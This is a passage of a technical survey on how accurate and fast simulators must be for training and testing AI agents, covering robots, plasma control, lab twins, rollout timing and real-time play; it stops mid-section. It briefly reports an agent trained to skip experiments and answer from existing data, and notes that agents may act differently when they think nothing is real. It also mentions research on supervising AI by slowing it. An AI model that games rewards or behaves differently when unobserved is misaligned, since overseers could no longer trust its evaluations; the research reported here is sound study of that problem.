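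Inaccurate physics isn't always the reason a robot does badly. *AffordSim* (2026) trained policies in simulation for household tasks such as pouring and hanging up a mug, and the best succeeded in only 25% of real attempts. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation, and the same tasks were hard in both settings, so the paper concludes that the tasks themselves were the problem. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) simulated a flexible robot arm with software made for rigid parts. On two tasks, the real arm succeeded 76% and 78% of the time, compared with 73% in simulation. With just over 20 real attempts at each task, the small advantage could be luck, but the crude simulation clearly didn't ruin the policy.

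Cloth, rope and other soft objects show the widest gap between simulation and reality in He and Xu's survey. In a 2018 experiment with randomised simulation, a real robot succeeded at the easiest cloth task about 90% of the time, but at hanging a cloth up only about 47% of the time and at folding one diagonally about 40%. Camera images don't show how stretchy a cloth is, and a fold depends on contact along its whole length. For soft objects, changing what the robot takes from simulation has helped more than adding randomisation. For example, one team transferred a single flinging movement that spreads a cloth out, then adjusted it on the real robot.

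All these success rates come from the teams that built the systems. He and Xu graded 185 claims about transfer in robot learning, including transfer between tasks, between robots, and from simulation to reality. Only 15 combined a properly controlled comparison with a measure of how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication of any of them.

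## How much fidelity scientific and engineering tasks need

A rough simulator is enough to train a walking robot, but developers now want agents that can control a fusion plasma, tune a chemical process or work out why an experiment failed. Researchers disagree about how much more accurate simulators for these tasks have to be.

Whether a simulator is accurate enough for a task depends less on how difficult the science is than on whether the agent gets quick feedback on its errors and whether the simulator's builder knew which effects to include. A fairly simple simulator was enough to train a policy that then controlled the magnets of a real fusion device. By contrast, a simulator that tracks every drop of liquid on a laboratory robot omitted the thin film of dye left inside the pipette tips, and that film put about 40% too much dye into some samples.

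### Why the demands rise

Many scientific tasks have long chains of steps that depend on one another. In a chemical synthesis, each reaction starts from the product of the one before. If a simulator overestimates the yield of every reaction by 5%, it overestimates the final yield of a twenty-step synthesis by a factor of 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7.

Agents that do science also have more possible actions, which makes it harder to check a simulator for mistakes that they could exploit. A cart-pole agent has two possible actions, and a developer can check that the simulator handles both. A chemistry agent that can set ten quantities, such as temperature and acidity, to five values each has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible experiments, too many for anyone to check.

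The hardest errors to guard against come from effects that a simulator's builder didn't know about. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026), a set of test tasks built from the records of real laboratories, includes an example. Physicists had noticed unexplained bursts of heat in a very cold detector, and experiments eventually traced them to the detector's silicon crystal rather than its metal film. If someone had earlier built a simulator in which the bursts came from the film, an agent experimenting in it would have confirmed the wrong explanation every time. Randomising the thickness of the film wouldn't have helped, because the simulated crystal would still have produced no bursts.

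### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a result from reinforcement learning theory, shows how quickly the accuracy a simulation needs can grow with the length of a task. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a version of it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002).

Suppose the same policy runs for H steps in a simulator and in reality, from the same starting state. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so the highest possible return is H. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the simulator gives any set of possible next states a probability within e of the true one. At each step, there is then a chance of at most e that the simulated run departs from the real one. After t steps:

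chance that the two runs have parted ≤ e × t

Until they part, both runs earn the same rewards. Afterwards, their rewards can differ by at most 1 per step. The expected reward after t steps is therefore off by at most e × t, and adding this up over the whole run gives:

error in predicted return ≤ e × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = eH(H − 1)/2

To keep this within 5% of the highest possible return, e can be at most 0.1 ÷ (H − 1).

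| Steps in the task (H) | Largest error per step (e) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 |

A task with a hundred times as many steps thus needs a simulator that is a hundred times as accurate at each step. If the simulator's estimate of a policy's performance can be off by 5%, a developer who uses it to choose between policies could lose twice that much performance, because the simulator might overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one.

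This is a worst case, in which a single departure can lose the agent all its later reward. A chemist who ruins the only sample in step three is in roughly that position. In many tasks, though, the effects of mistakes fade. If the two runs always come back together within k steps, they differ at a given moment only if they parted during the last k steps. The chance of that is at most e × k, so the total error is at most ekH. An e of 0.05 ÷ k therefore keeps the error within 5%, however long the task is. With k = 10, that is an error of 0.005 per step.

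The lemma also counts any difference in outcome, however small, as a full error. If a simulated cube always stops a tenth of a millimetre from where the real one would, the two outcomes never match exactly, so e is 1 and the bound is useless, as it would be for almost any real task. Engineers can therefore seldom use the lemma to decide whether a particular simulator is good enough. But it explains why feedback matters so much, and why it's risky to let an agent reach states where nobody has checked the simulator, since the bound holds only if e is small in every state the policy reaches.

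### Holding a plasma in shape

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas heated to many millions of degrees. The plasma can drift or change shape within thousandths of a second, so the magnets need constant adjustment to keep it off the walls.

Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, trained a policy in simulation to control the plasma in a tokamak in Lausanne, as described in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022). The policy reads magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The simulator calculates how the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma affect one another. It represents the plasma's interior with a few numbers, such as electrical resistance, instead of simulating the turbulence there. The team varied these numbers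 at random during training.

The simulation was slow by the standards of reinforcement learning. One copy ran slower than real time because solving the equations for each step took more than the tenth of a millisecond available. The team ran many copies in parallel and used an algorithm that learns repeatedly from stored experience, and training took days.

The policy then controlled the real tokamak without further training. It held the plasma in several shapes, and in one test it kept the plasma's edge within about a centimetre of the target on average. It also held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

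One second of control takes 10,000 steps, so in the worst case the simulation lemma would require an error of no more than one in 100,000 per step. The simulator describes the plasma's interior with a few numbers, so it is surely less accurate than that. It was still good enough, because the policy receives new measurements every tenth of a millisecond and can correct any drift. The team also ended any training episode that reached conditions they knew the simulator handled badly, so the policy learned to avoid them.

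Other plasma behaviour is much harder to calculate. In a tearing instability, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, which can let the plasma escape. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Jaemin Seo, Egemen Kolemen and colleagues trained a neural network on measurements from earlier runs of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and used it as the simulator. A controller trained in this simulator kept the predicted risk of an instability below a chosen level on the real machine. The method depends on a large archive of runs from the same machine, which a newly built reactor wouldn't have.

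### Controlling a flow

Water or air moving past a cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides, and these increase drag. Jean Rabault and colleagues simulated a slow, two-dimensional version in *Artificial neural networks trained through deep reinforcement learning discover control strategies for active flow control* (2019). Their policy took the flow's velocity at 151 points as input and controlled two small jets on the cylinder. It learned to weaken the vortices and reduced drag by about 8% in the simulation.

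Faster flows become turbulent, and the computation needed to follow every eddy grows very quickly. It depends on the Reynolds number, Re, which rises with the speed and size of the flow and falls with the fluid's viscosity. The number of grid cells grows roughly as Re^(9/4), and the number of time steps needed for the flow to pass the object once grows as Re^(3/4). So:

total work ∝ Re^(9/4) × Re^(3/4) = Re³

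Simulating a flow ten times as fast takes about a thousand times as much computation. Extra processors can help with the additional cells, but not with the additional time steps, whose number grows by a factor of 10^(3/4) ≈ 5.6. Engineers usually replace the small eddies with approximate formulas. These are least reliable where the flow separates from a surface, and controllers are often meant to influence that separation.

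Dixia Fan, Liu Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by training an agent in a real water tank. In *Reinforcement learning for bluff body active flow control in experiments and simulations* (2020), a carriage towed a large cylinder through the water while the agent set the speeds of two small rotating cylinders behind it. After tens of automatic runs, the agent had found a strategy about as good as the best one from a long series of planned experiments. The researchers then used simulations to explain why it worked. A simulator that runs slower than the tank is of little use for training an agent that needs only tens of short trials.

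### Pipettes, dyes and proteins

In laboratory work, a simulator can be very fast if it leaves out the chemistry. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system that Google built around a pipetting robot. VERID keeps a record of the position, volume and contents of every container. Before the robot does anything, the agent must run its plan on a copy of this record. Simulating an overnight incubation takes almost no time, because the program only has to move the clock forward.

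These trial runs catch many mistakes. In one, the simulator rejected an agent's plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough together, because the tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long.

Real runs with food dyes then revealed effects that the simulator didn't include. In one test, an agent diluted dyes in eleven steps, each of which should have halved the concentration. The pipette tips were at the very bottom of each well, where dense dye had collected, so 68 to 70% of the dye went on to the next well instead of 50%. At that rate, the last well would have about 35 times the intended concentration. A human operator found the cause by watching a video. After the agent raised the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixed the liquid better, each step diluted the dye by a factor of 1.92 to 1.99, close to the intended 2.

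The film of dye was harder to find. After the simulator rejected the eight-tip plan, the agent used seven tips to mix a trough of concentrated dye and kept the eighth dry. Samples from the eighth tip then looked too weak. When the agent repeated the test with a different tip kept dry, the apparent fault moved to that tip. The dry tip's samples had therefore been accurate, and the other seven tips carried a film of dye that washed off into theirs. Delley and colleagues point out that repeating the original measurement would have given the same wrong result each time.

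A programmer could now add the film to VERID so that later agents could learn about it in simulation, but someone had to discover it on the real robot first. Agents can also record such lessons themselves. When identifying mixed dyes from camera images, one agent finished with an error score of 307, where zero is perfect, and left notes on problems such as colours too strong for the camera to measure. An agent that received these notes scored 58 on the next set of mixtures. This is only one pair of runs, and agents that had to plan all their measurements in advance did slightly worse with notes than without.

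Omitted effects are a larger problem with proteins. Computer models can propose and rank new proteins that should bind to a chosen target. According to Delley and colleagues, 60% to more than 80% of the top-ranked designs typically fail when researchers test them. Some fold into the wrong shape, and cells fail to produce others at all.

Other simulators train robots to handle laboratory equipment. *SciHorizon-ELAB* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that turns written laboratory protocols into simulated robot tasks, 300 so far. The best of three policies succeeded in 49.7% of attempts on ten representative tasks. The simulations represent liquids and powders only as a record of what each container holds. That is probably enough for learning to pick up a flask and put it in the right place, but the simulator can't show whether a liquid splashed or two powders reacted.

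### Building a twin from a laboratory's records

Wan and Zhu's simulated laboratories give results for experiments, including some that nobody has done. Each of their 52 tasks starts at some point in a real laboratory's past. The agent under test receives the notebooks and data that existed then, and has to work out something the laboratory found later. It requests experiments in ordinary language, within a limited budget. A second agent, the laboratory's "twin", supplies the results, and a third marks the final report.

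If the real laboratory did the experiment, the twin looks up the result. If the laboratory did a similar experiment, the twin runs a small program fitted to the laboratory's measurements. This program covers only settings near the recorded ones, and Wan and Zhu wrote down the basis for each extension in advance, such as a trend reported in the literature. If neither the records nor the literature covers a quantity, the twin reports that it has reached the limit of the simulation and charges nothing. In the evaluation runs, 53% of readings came directly from the records and 23% from programs fitted to the laboratory's data.

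A language model can also play a laboratory without any of this machinery, but it does so badly. In a pilot study on 12 of the tasks, Wan and Zhu repeated requests whose real results they knew:

| What answered the request | Departed from the record | Changed when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the task description | 41% | 31% |
| Language model with the laboratory's raw records | 14% | 8% |
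| Purpose-built twin | 2% | 4% |

All three used the same language model, so the improvement came from the records and the fitted programs. In another pilot, a model made up its own metabolic curve, which was about 20 times slower than the real one.

A twin of this kind can save a great deal of time, because looking up a result is just as quick however long the original experiment took. In one task, the agent has to find which of 15 compounds lengthen the lives of laboratory worms, which live for about three weeks. It can plan several rounds of trials without waiting weeks for the results of each.

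The programs' answers are also accurate near the recorded settings. Wan and Zhu set aside some of the measurements from three laboratories and rebuilt the programs without them. The median error was 0.74% for settings between the recorded ones and 2.47% for settings outside their range.

A simulated result may depend on an assumption. In a task about dating old bones, one agent measured very small samples after cleaning them with ultrasound, and the reading depended entirely on the program's assumption about how much residue was left. When Wan and Zhu substituted another plausible assumption, the agent changed its advice about such samples. Most conclusions in these tests didn't change. A twin can show whether an agent would have made a known discovery, but it can't produce a new one.

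Current models make these discoveries less than half the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 45.0 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 40.2. A report that gets any central point wrong scores zero. The tasks are solvable, though, since repeating the steps of an expert solution earned 97.8 on average.

In 12 of the 16 runs where Opus 5.5 scored zero on tasks that needed experiments, it failed because it chose badly what to test. Most often, it accepted an explanation without running an experiment that could have ruled it out. In one case, a test for sugar in oyster tissue read about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and found no fault, but never tested the one-microlitre transfer that was delivering only about 70% of the sample. A simulator with perfect pipettes could not have reproduced this problem. Lack of money was seldom the obstacle. When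 Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for eight failed runs that had used nearly all of theirs, only two succeeded.

### Worlds with invented laws

If agents mainly lack skill in scientific method, they may be able to practise in worlds with invented scientific laws. These laws would have to be consistent, but they wouldn't have to match real chemistry.

*ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) presents a simulator in which a researcher assembles a chemical world from parts such as a reactor, a distillation step and measuring instruments. The agent knows which operations and instruments it can use but not the laws that determine the results. The researcher can change one hidden law and keep everything else the same, including the random noise.

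One example changes how a product divides between two liquids that don't mix. In another, the materials in an electrochemical cell keep their names but exchange some of their hidden properties, so an agent that relies on what it remembers about a material will make mistakes. No real laboratory could make such a clean comparison. So far, Qiu and colleagues have shown that the worlds work as designed and that an agent can complete an experiment in one. They don't report whether agents notice the changed laws or learn anything that helps in a real laboratory.

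*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) contains 27 families of problems, ranging from classic puzzles to simulated physics and chemistry. In the easiest version of one, the agent has five tests to find the contaminated sample among 32, and it can run each test on a mixture of samples. Each test has to halve the number of suspects, because 2⁵ = 32. In other families, the agent has to find a hidden physical law, a fault in a circuit or the mechanism of a reaction.

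*ChemWorld* is best suited to studying how an agent responds to one changed law, while Lorup's problems are designed to reward reasoning and little else. Lorup tested each difficulty level by running several scripted programs on 64 examples. To accept a level, Lorup required that a program that reasons carefully from the evidence solve at least 75% of them, that the best plausible program that didn't reason solve at most 25%, and that programs using particular shortcuts solve at most 35%. These checks make it less likely that a high score comes from guessing, though they can't rule out a shortcut that nobody thought of.

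The skills that ought to transfer from such worlds are general ones, such as choosing an experiment that separates two explanations, keeping usable notes and recognising when the evidence is too weak. There is some evidence that a narrow skill of this kind does transfer. In *Optimizing Chemical Reactions with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Zhenpeng Zhou, Xiaocheng Li and Richard Zare trained a network on made-up mathematical functions that stood in for reactions. The network then found the best conditions for each of four real reactions, run in tiny droplets, within 30 minutes. It had learned how to search for a high yield, which required no knowledge of chemistry. Each trial was short, and the network had only a few settings to choose.

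It's less clear that an agent can learn to suspect an effect nobody has mentioned. In most of Lorup's problems, the agent knows what kinds of explanation are possible. When Lorup made one puzzle harder by adding one or two false test results, and told the agent how many there were, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still solved seven or eight out of eight examples at every level. It could work through all the possibilities. An agent with a faulty pipette isn't given a list of possible causes that includes a film of dye. *ChemWorld* might help, because a researcher can change a law without telling the agent.

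Long tasks remain difficult even when the simulator makes no errors. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 8 of 14 campaigns with eight or more stages, in which old results disappear from view unless the agent writes them down. The scripted program solved 13. In still longer campaigns, Lorup found that failed runs often depended on measurements the agent hadn't noted properly. Practice in simple worlds might fix that problem, though more fidelity wouldn't.

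### What agents gained from training

Lorup first trained a small language model, with 9 billion parameters, on the model's own successful attempts. The model's success rate on the families it practised rose from 9.0% to 14.8%, partly because it made fewer formatting mistakes. On three families kept out of training, its success rate rose from 8.3% to 16.7%, with all the improvement in two of them.

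A separate reinforcement learning experiment produced a much larger gain. It trained an agent on simulated replication studies, in which the agent receives a scientific claim and the data behind it, plans a new experiment, and decides whether the claim holds. The agent has to avoid errors such as treating ten measurements of one mouse as if they came from ten mice. Training on 384 of these simulated studies, with eight attempts at each, took 9.4 hours on one GPU. That averages one attempt every 11 seconds, whereas a real replication can take months.

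| Test | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| New replication worlds | 22.1% | 72.1% |
| Comparing two measuring methods | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Broader analysis of laboratory data | 50.1% | 60.5% |
| Complete workflows using published cancer-research data | 44.7% | 45.4% |

Training made the model much better at the kind of problem it had practised but helped only slightly with other work. The ten-point rise in broader data analysis came from finishing more answers in the required format, and accuracy on questions the model answered both before and after training stayed at about 64%. The last row may understate the benefit for the cancer-research workflows, because an earlier version from the same training run scored 58.6% on them. However, that test drew on only three original experiments.

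Practice on a mixture of replication and method-comparison problems helped the model with both. In a second run, Lorup replaced a third of the replication worlds with comparisons of measuring methods, and the model then reached 58.3% on replication and 32.8% on method comparison. This suggests that developers will need many kinds of invented world to teach a broad experimental skill, and each kind takes work to design.

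Training can also teach an agent to avoid experiments. In one of Lorup's families, the questions are about what happens when two causes act together, which the agent can find out by changing them and observing the result. The small model answered 22% of these questions from existing data, without running such an experiment, before training and 79% after. Its success rate in that family hardly changed, because estimates from the existing data were sometimes close enough to count as correct. Lorup recommends rewarding an answer in such cases only if the agent also ran the relevant experiment.

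## When the agent or its tools are slower than the simulated world

A small neural network can choose a simulated robot's next movement in about a millisecond. A large language model may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it acts, and the speed of its environment then matters much less. Suppose such an agent thinks for 2 seconds per action, and engineers cut the computing time of its environment's step from 1 second to 1 millisecond:

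speed-up = (2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 0.001) ≈ 1.5

The environment is now a thousand times faster, but by Amdahl's law the agent gets through its actions only 1.5 times as fast. If the agent thought for 1 millisecond per action, it would get through them about 500 times as fast.

A faster environment helps language-model agents, but the gain is limited. Measurements of coding agents suggest that even an environment that responded instantly would rarely make a run more than about two and a half times as fast. In training, developers can often gain nearly as much by not making the whole system wait for its slowest run.

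### Where a coding agent's time goes

A coding agent usually works in a container, a closed-off workspace on a server with its own files and programs. The system starts the container, the model alternates between writing text and running commands, and a grader scores the result:

time for one run = start-up + Σ (model's time + environment's time, for each action) + scoring

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) timed 144 software-repair runs, which averaged about 6 minutes with one model and 11 with another. The model's thinking took 40 to 45% of the time, starting the container and the agent program took 31 to 48%, and running commands took 13 to 24%. Most of the start-up time went on preparing the container's files, which totalled 3.5 GB on average. Most of the command time went on running the software's own tests.

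The environment's share of the time was lower in other measurements. In *JS²* (2026), the model took 99.87% of the time on short Python exercises, where the environment only runs a few lines of code, and 60 to 72% on web searches, where the agent waits for pages to load. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that commands took 39% of the time on average across three sets of coding tasks. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), that share ranged from 13 to 48%, depending on the tasks and on the program that connects the model to its tools.

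| Work | Share of time outside the model | Speed-up if that share fell to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python exercises | 0.13% | 1.001× |
| Web search | 28–40% | 1.4–1.7× |
| Coding, commands only | 13–48% | 1.1–1.9× |
| Coding, commands and start-up | 55–60% | 2.2–2.5× |

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, July 2026) measured the environment without any model, running identical commands in four kinds of workspace, from simple containers to full virtual machines. Start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110 when the job was only a trivial command. When the job included downloading a code repository, patching it and testing it, the slowest workspace took only about 1.9 times as long as the fastest. A run of 150 actions took between 23.4 and 42.5 seconds, a difference that adds up to 5,316 hours of machine time over a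 million runs.

A model that thinks for 2 seconds per action adds 300 seconds to each run. Moving from the slowest workspace to the fastest then shortens the run from 342.5 to 323.4 seconds, about 6%. The researchers work at Daytona, which sells hosted workspaces, the kind that started fastest in their tests.

### What training adds

In training, the system also has to update the model. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a model with 8 billion parameters that was learning to repair software. An average training step took 366 seconds. Generating text took 54% of that time, updating the model 23% and starting environments 15%. If the environments had started instantly, training would have run about 1.2 times as fast.

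When some environments failed to start properly, a step took 513 seconds, and start-up accounted for 78% of the rollout phase. Such failures happened in about one in ten steps on the company's production system. At that rate, they would add about 15 seconds to the average step, while ordinary start-up adds about 55.

In measurements from September 2026, *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that rollouts took 81.8% of the training time, even with four times as many GPUs for rollouts as for updates. This figure combines the model's writing with the environment's responses, so it doesn't show how slow the environment was. Rollouts can take most of the training time even when there is no environment. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) measured a share of 49% for a model that only wrote answers,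 and 58% when it reasoned at greater length.

The *PEARL* experiments also showed that adding 50% more GPUs shortened the rollouts by only 10.3%. For each new token (a word or part of a word) that a language model writes, the GPUs must read the model's weights from memory. If a developer spreads the same runs over more GPUs, each group of GPUs still reads all the weights but serves fewer runs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited GPUs, the rollouts would take 216 seconds, compared with 164 for the update.

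### Waiting for the slowest run

In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, every run in a batch must finish before the model can learn from any of them. Run lengths vary widely. In tests reported in *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three quarters of the runs finished within the first 30% of the rollout phase, and many GPUs then sat idle until the last runs finished. The slowest coding run in *Heddle* (2026) took more than four times as long as the median.

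Longer tasks mean longer waits. In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to build whole software projects from written descriptions. With the smaller of their two models, an attempt took 1.93 hours on average. The learning algorithm compares 16 attempts at the same project, so it has to wait for the slowest, which took 2.96 hours on average. A faster environment shortens this wait only if it speeds up the slowest attempts.

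One remedy is length-aware scheduling. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts more runs than the GPUs can handle at once, trains on those that finish first, then returns to the rest. This reduced the GPUs' idle share during rollouts from 74% to under 6%. The system would otherwise learn mostly from short answers, so it takes no new problems until it has finished all the old ones. The tests used logic puzzles and mathematics, where no environment adds delays.

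Asynchronous training removes the wait in a different way. Some GPUs keep running agents while others update the model, as in OpenAI Five's training. This works badly if the developer divides the GPUs wrongly. Wang and colleagues compared three arrangements for 48 updates of a very large model:

| Arrangement | Hours |
|---|---|
| Fixed groups of GPUs for rollouts and for updates | 134.6 |
| All GPUs alternate between the two jobs | 91.5 |
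| GPUs move to updating as the rollouts need fewer of them | 75.4 |

The fixed division was slowest because the GPUs used for updates were idle during rollouts that lasted hours. The third arrangement is the *QwenGyre* system, and its training scores matched those of the other two.

The same idea applies on a smaller scale to the environment. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes separate groups of workers for starting containers, running agents and scoring results, so one run can start while another waits for its tests to finish.

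### The cost of learning from an outdated policy

A drawback of asynchronous training is that the model may be updated several times between the start of a run and when it learns from that run. The number of updates in between is called the policy lag. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up during a run from the lag that builds up while the finished run waits to be used for training. If a run takes three hours and the model is updated every hour, the policy lag is already three updates when the run ends. A faster environment reduces this lag because the model has less time to change during the run.

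A large lag can ruin training. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), a model trained with a lag of 1 kept a test score of about 0.30. With a lag of 8, the score rose to about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, looked for a rule that predicts such collapses. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, and S, the number of updates before the rollout GPUs receive a new copy of the model. They found that

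largest stable learning rate ≈ c ÷ S

where c depends on the model and the set-up. If the rollout GPUs get a new copy every 16 updates instead of every 4, each update can be only about a quarter as large. Among runs that did collapse, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before it happened. A developer who lowers the rate and sees the score still rising may therefore only have postponed the problem.

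These results come from training without correction for lag. An algorithm can correct for lag by giving less weight to actions that the current policy would no longer choose, or by limiting updates in other ways. With a lag of 16, training with the method in *GAC* (2026) gave a score of 53.7% on reasoning tests, compared with 53.8% for synchronous training, while other methods scored 4 to 5 points lower. *COPC* (2026) reports stable training with a lag of 64 at 1.7 times the speed of synchronous training. Outdated data can therefore do little harm if the correction is good, though these tests involved mathematics and search, where runs are much shorter than in *QwenGyre*.

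### Starting from a saved state

Most remedies change when the waiting happens, but reusing saved states also reduces how much the model has to compute. Suppose a task takes 60 actions and the difficult part begins after 40. Eight complete attempts take 8 × 60 = 480 actions. If the system saves the state after 40 actions and starts eight attempts from there, it needs only 40 + 8 × 20 = 200. This reduces the work by a factor of 2.4 for both the model and the environment, whereas a faster simulator would not reduce the model's work at all. However, all eight attempts share the same first 40 actions, so the model sees less variety.

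*Belayer* (2026) explains that a saved state must combine the model's conversation record with the container's files and running programs from the same moment. Otherwise the record might include a fix to a line of code that is still broken in the restored copy. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a system that can return to a recent state within milliseconds and start many copies from it.

Restoring a saved state becomes unreliable when a task involves the outside world. The system in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) closes all network connections when it restores a state, and it can't guarantee that events will happen the same way again if the agent uses an external service. For example, restoring a container doesn't return an online shop's stock to its earlier level.

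### A world that waits has no minimum speed

The second meaning of "a lower bound" is the lowest speed at which a simulation is still worth running. In lockstep, where the world waits for the agent, a simulator that needs a minute for each step returns the same observation as one that needs a millisecond, so there is no minimum speed from the agent's side. A slow simulation only takes more of the developers' time and money.

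A simulation again has a minimum speed when anything in the loop runs at its own pace, such as a person, a real machine or a live website. The simulation must keep up with that participant, and often it can't run faster either. If a person shares a simulated kitchen with a robot, running the kitchen at ten times real time leaves the person a tenth of the usual time to react.

People can also slow down a coding agent that is otherwise in lockstep. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed 253,000 commands from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Half of the commands had at most about 0.13 seconds of overhead beyond their running time, but the 1% with the most overhead had at least 10 seconds. *TraceLab* suggests that these commands often had to wait for a person or an automatic check to approve them.

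Parts of a simulation can also depend on real time without developers noticing. Wang and colleagues point out that the program connecting a model to its tools may time out if the model replies late, so a run can fail because the GPUs were busy. A web server the agent started in its container also keeps running while the model generates its reply. Developers who want true lockstep have to pause such programs or give them simulated clocks.

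### When the world does not wait

An agent that controls a robot or plays a live game has to act while its surroundings change. In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) analysed how much reward a slow agent must lose compared with one that acts ideally at every step. They divided the loss into parts that come from learning, inaction and delay.

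If the world changes every 0.1 seconds and the agent needs 2 seconds to choose an action, 20 steps pass for each decision. In 19 of them, the agent follows some default, such as repeating its last action. If the default is a bad choice, it hurts the agent's performance however long the agent trains.

More hardware can solve the inaction. Twenty copies of the model, started 0.1 seconds apart, together supply an action at every step. But each action still responds to what the world looked like 2 seconds earlier. In the worst case, the loss per decision from this delay grows in proportion to

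1 − p^(thinking time ÷ time between changes)

where p is the probability of the most likely next state, taken at the point where the world is hardest to predict. With p = 0.999, a delay of 20 steps gives about 0.02, and with p = 0.9 it gives about 0.88. Large, slow models can therefore manage in a predictable world but not in one full of surprises. Using staggered copies, Riemer and colleagues trained far larger models than usual on real-time versions of the Game Boy games Tetris and Pokémon.

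Experiments with StarCraft II show how much worse a slow agent can perform without such help. Leong (2024), in *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that took about 6 seconds to respond. It won about half its games against a fairly strong computer opponent when the game waited for it, and none when the game kept running. With extra delays, it lost even to the easiest opponent. For instance, it recognised an attack on its base, but its orders came too late.

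Leong was exploring whether people could supervise a very capable AI by slowing it down. A commenter objected that the model had never practised at these speeds, so the results might make slow agents look weaker than they are. A slow player could rely on defences that fire automatically and focus on long-term strategy.

Later work supports the objection, at least for simple games. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on Frogger and Snake. An agent trained in lockstep lost at least 97% of its reward when it had time to write only 50 tokens between game steps instead of 400. One trained under time pressure lost 18% on the kinds of task it had practised and 31% on a new kind.

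Three changes to the training produced this improvement. On the Snake tasks the agent had practised, at 50 tokens per step, the reward rose from 0.02 to 0.55 when the game no longer waited for the agent during training. It reached 0.60 when the agent could also see new positions while it was still reasoning, and 0.85 when training began with 1,600 tokens per step and the game gradually sped up.

Stronger models have the same problem if they learned in worlds that pause until they act. In *ROAR* (2026), a set of shooting games, Google's Gemini-3.1 Pro scored 0.78 when the players took turns and 0.04 when the game advanced every 40 milliseconds. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) warns that game tests which pause for the model hide this weakness.

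A simulation can prepare an agent for a world that doesn't wait without running in real time. Schneider and colleagues measured time in tokens, so their game advanced after every 50 tokens, however long the computer took to produce them. The simulation can then run at any speed, as in lockstep, while the agent still learns that thinking takes time. But the developer needs to know how fast the finished agent will generate tokens. At 100 tokens a second, 50 tokens correspond to half a second.

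The speed of the environment also affects which model does best under a deadline. In the simplest case:

number of actions = time allowed ÷ (model's time + environment's time)

Suppose a small model takes 1 second to choose each action, a large one takes 4, and both run for 1,000 seconds. If the environment responds instantly, the small model gets 1,000 actions and the large one 250. If each response takes 50 seconds, the small model gets about 20 actions and the large one about 19, so the quality of each action matters more.

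*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in four text adventure games. In one of them, with no delay and one to two minutes to play, an 8-billion-parameter model beat models with 14 and 32 billion. When each action took about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in all four games. A developer who makes an environment much faster may therefore gain more by also switching to a smaller, quicker model. But the model still has to be good enough for the task. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer did worse than the larger ones at every delay.

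## What fast simulated runs can show about an agent

Developers also use fast simulation to study agents they have already trained. They want to know, without waiting weeks or months, how a robot will cope in a kitchen or whether an agent that runs a shop will be honest with its suppliers. The results are useful only if the agent behaves in the simulation much as it would in the real world.

Simulated tests can predict fairly well which policy will do best when robots do short tasks. There is much less evidence for agents that run a simulated business for a year. There is least for how an agent treats others, partly because an agent may act differently when it thinks nothing around it is real.

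### Ranking robot policies

Genesis AI tests its robot models on hundreds of tasks, with hundreds of attempts at each. One round of tests on a single real robot would take more than 200 hours, with an operator present throughout. In simulation it takes less than half an hour, which is over 400 times faster. The attempts are short (20,000 attempts in 200 hours would average 36 seconds each), so they can be divided among many copies of the simulation.

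The company trains these models only on real-world data. If it also trained them in the simulator, a higher score might just mean that a model had adapted to the simulator's quirks.

To check the simulated scores, Genesis AI ran three models on 14 tasks, with 200 attempts per task, both in simulation and on real robots. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.93. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

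A high correlation doesn't mean that the simulated success rates are right. If the simulator overrated every model by 20 percentage points, the correlation would stay the same. Some of it may also come from tasks that are hard in both settings, which says little about which model is better. Genesis AI therefore also measured how badly the simulator misranks models:

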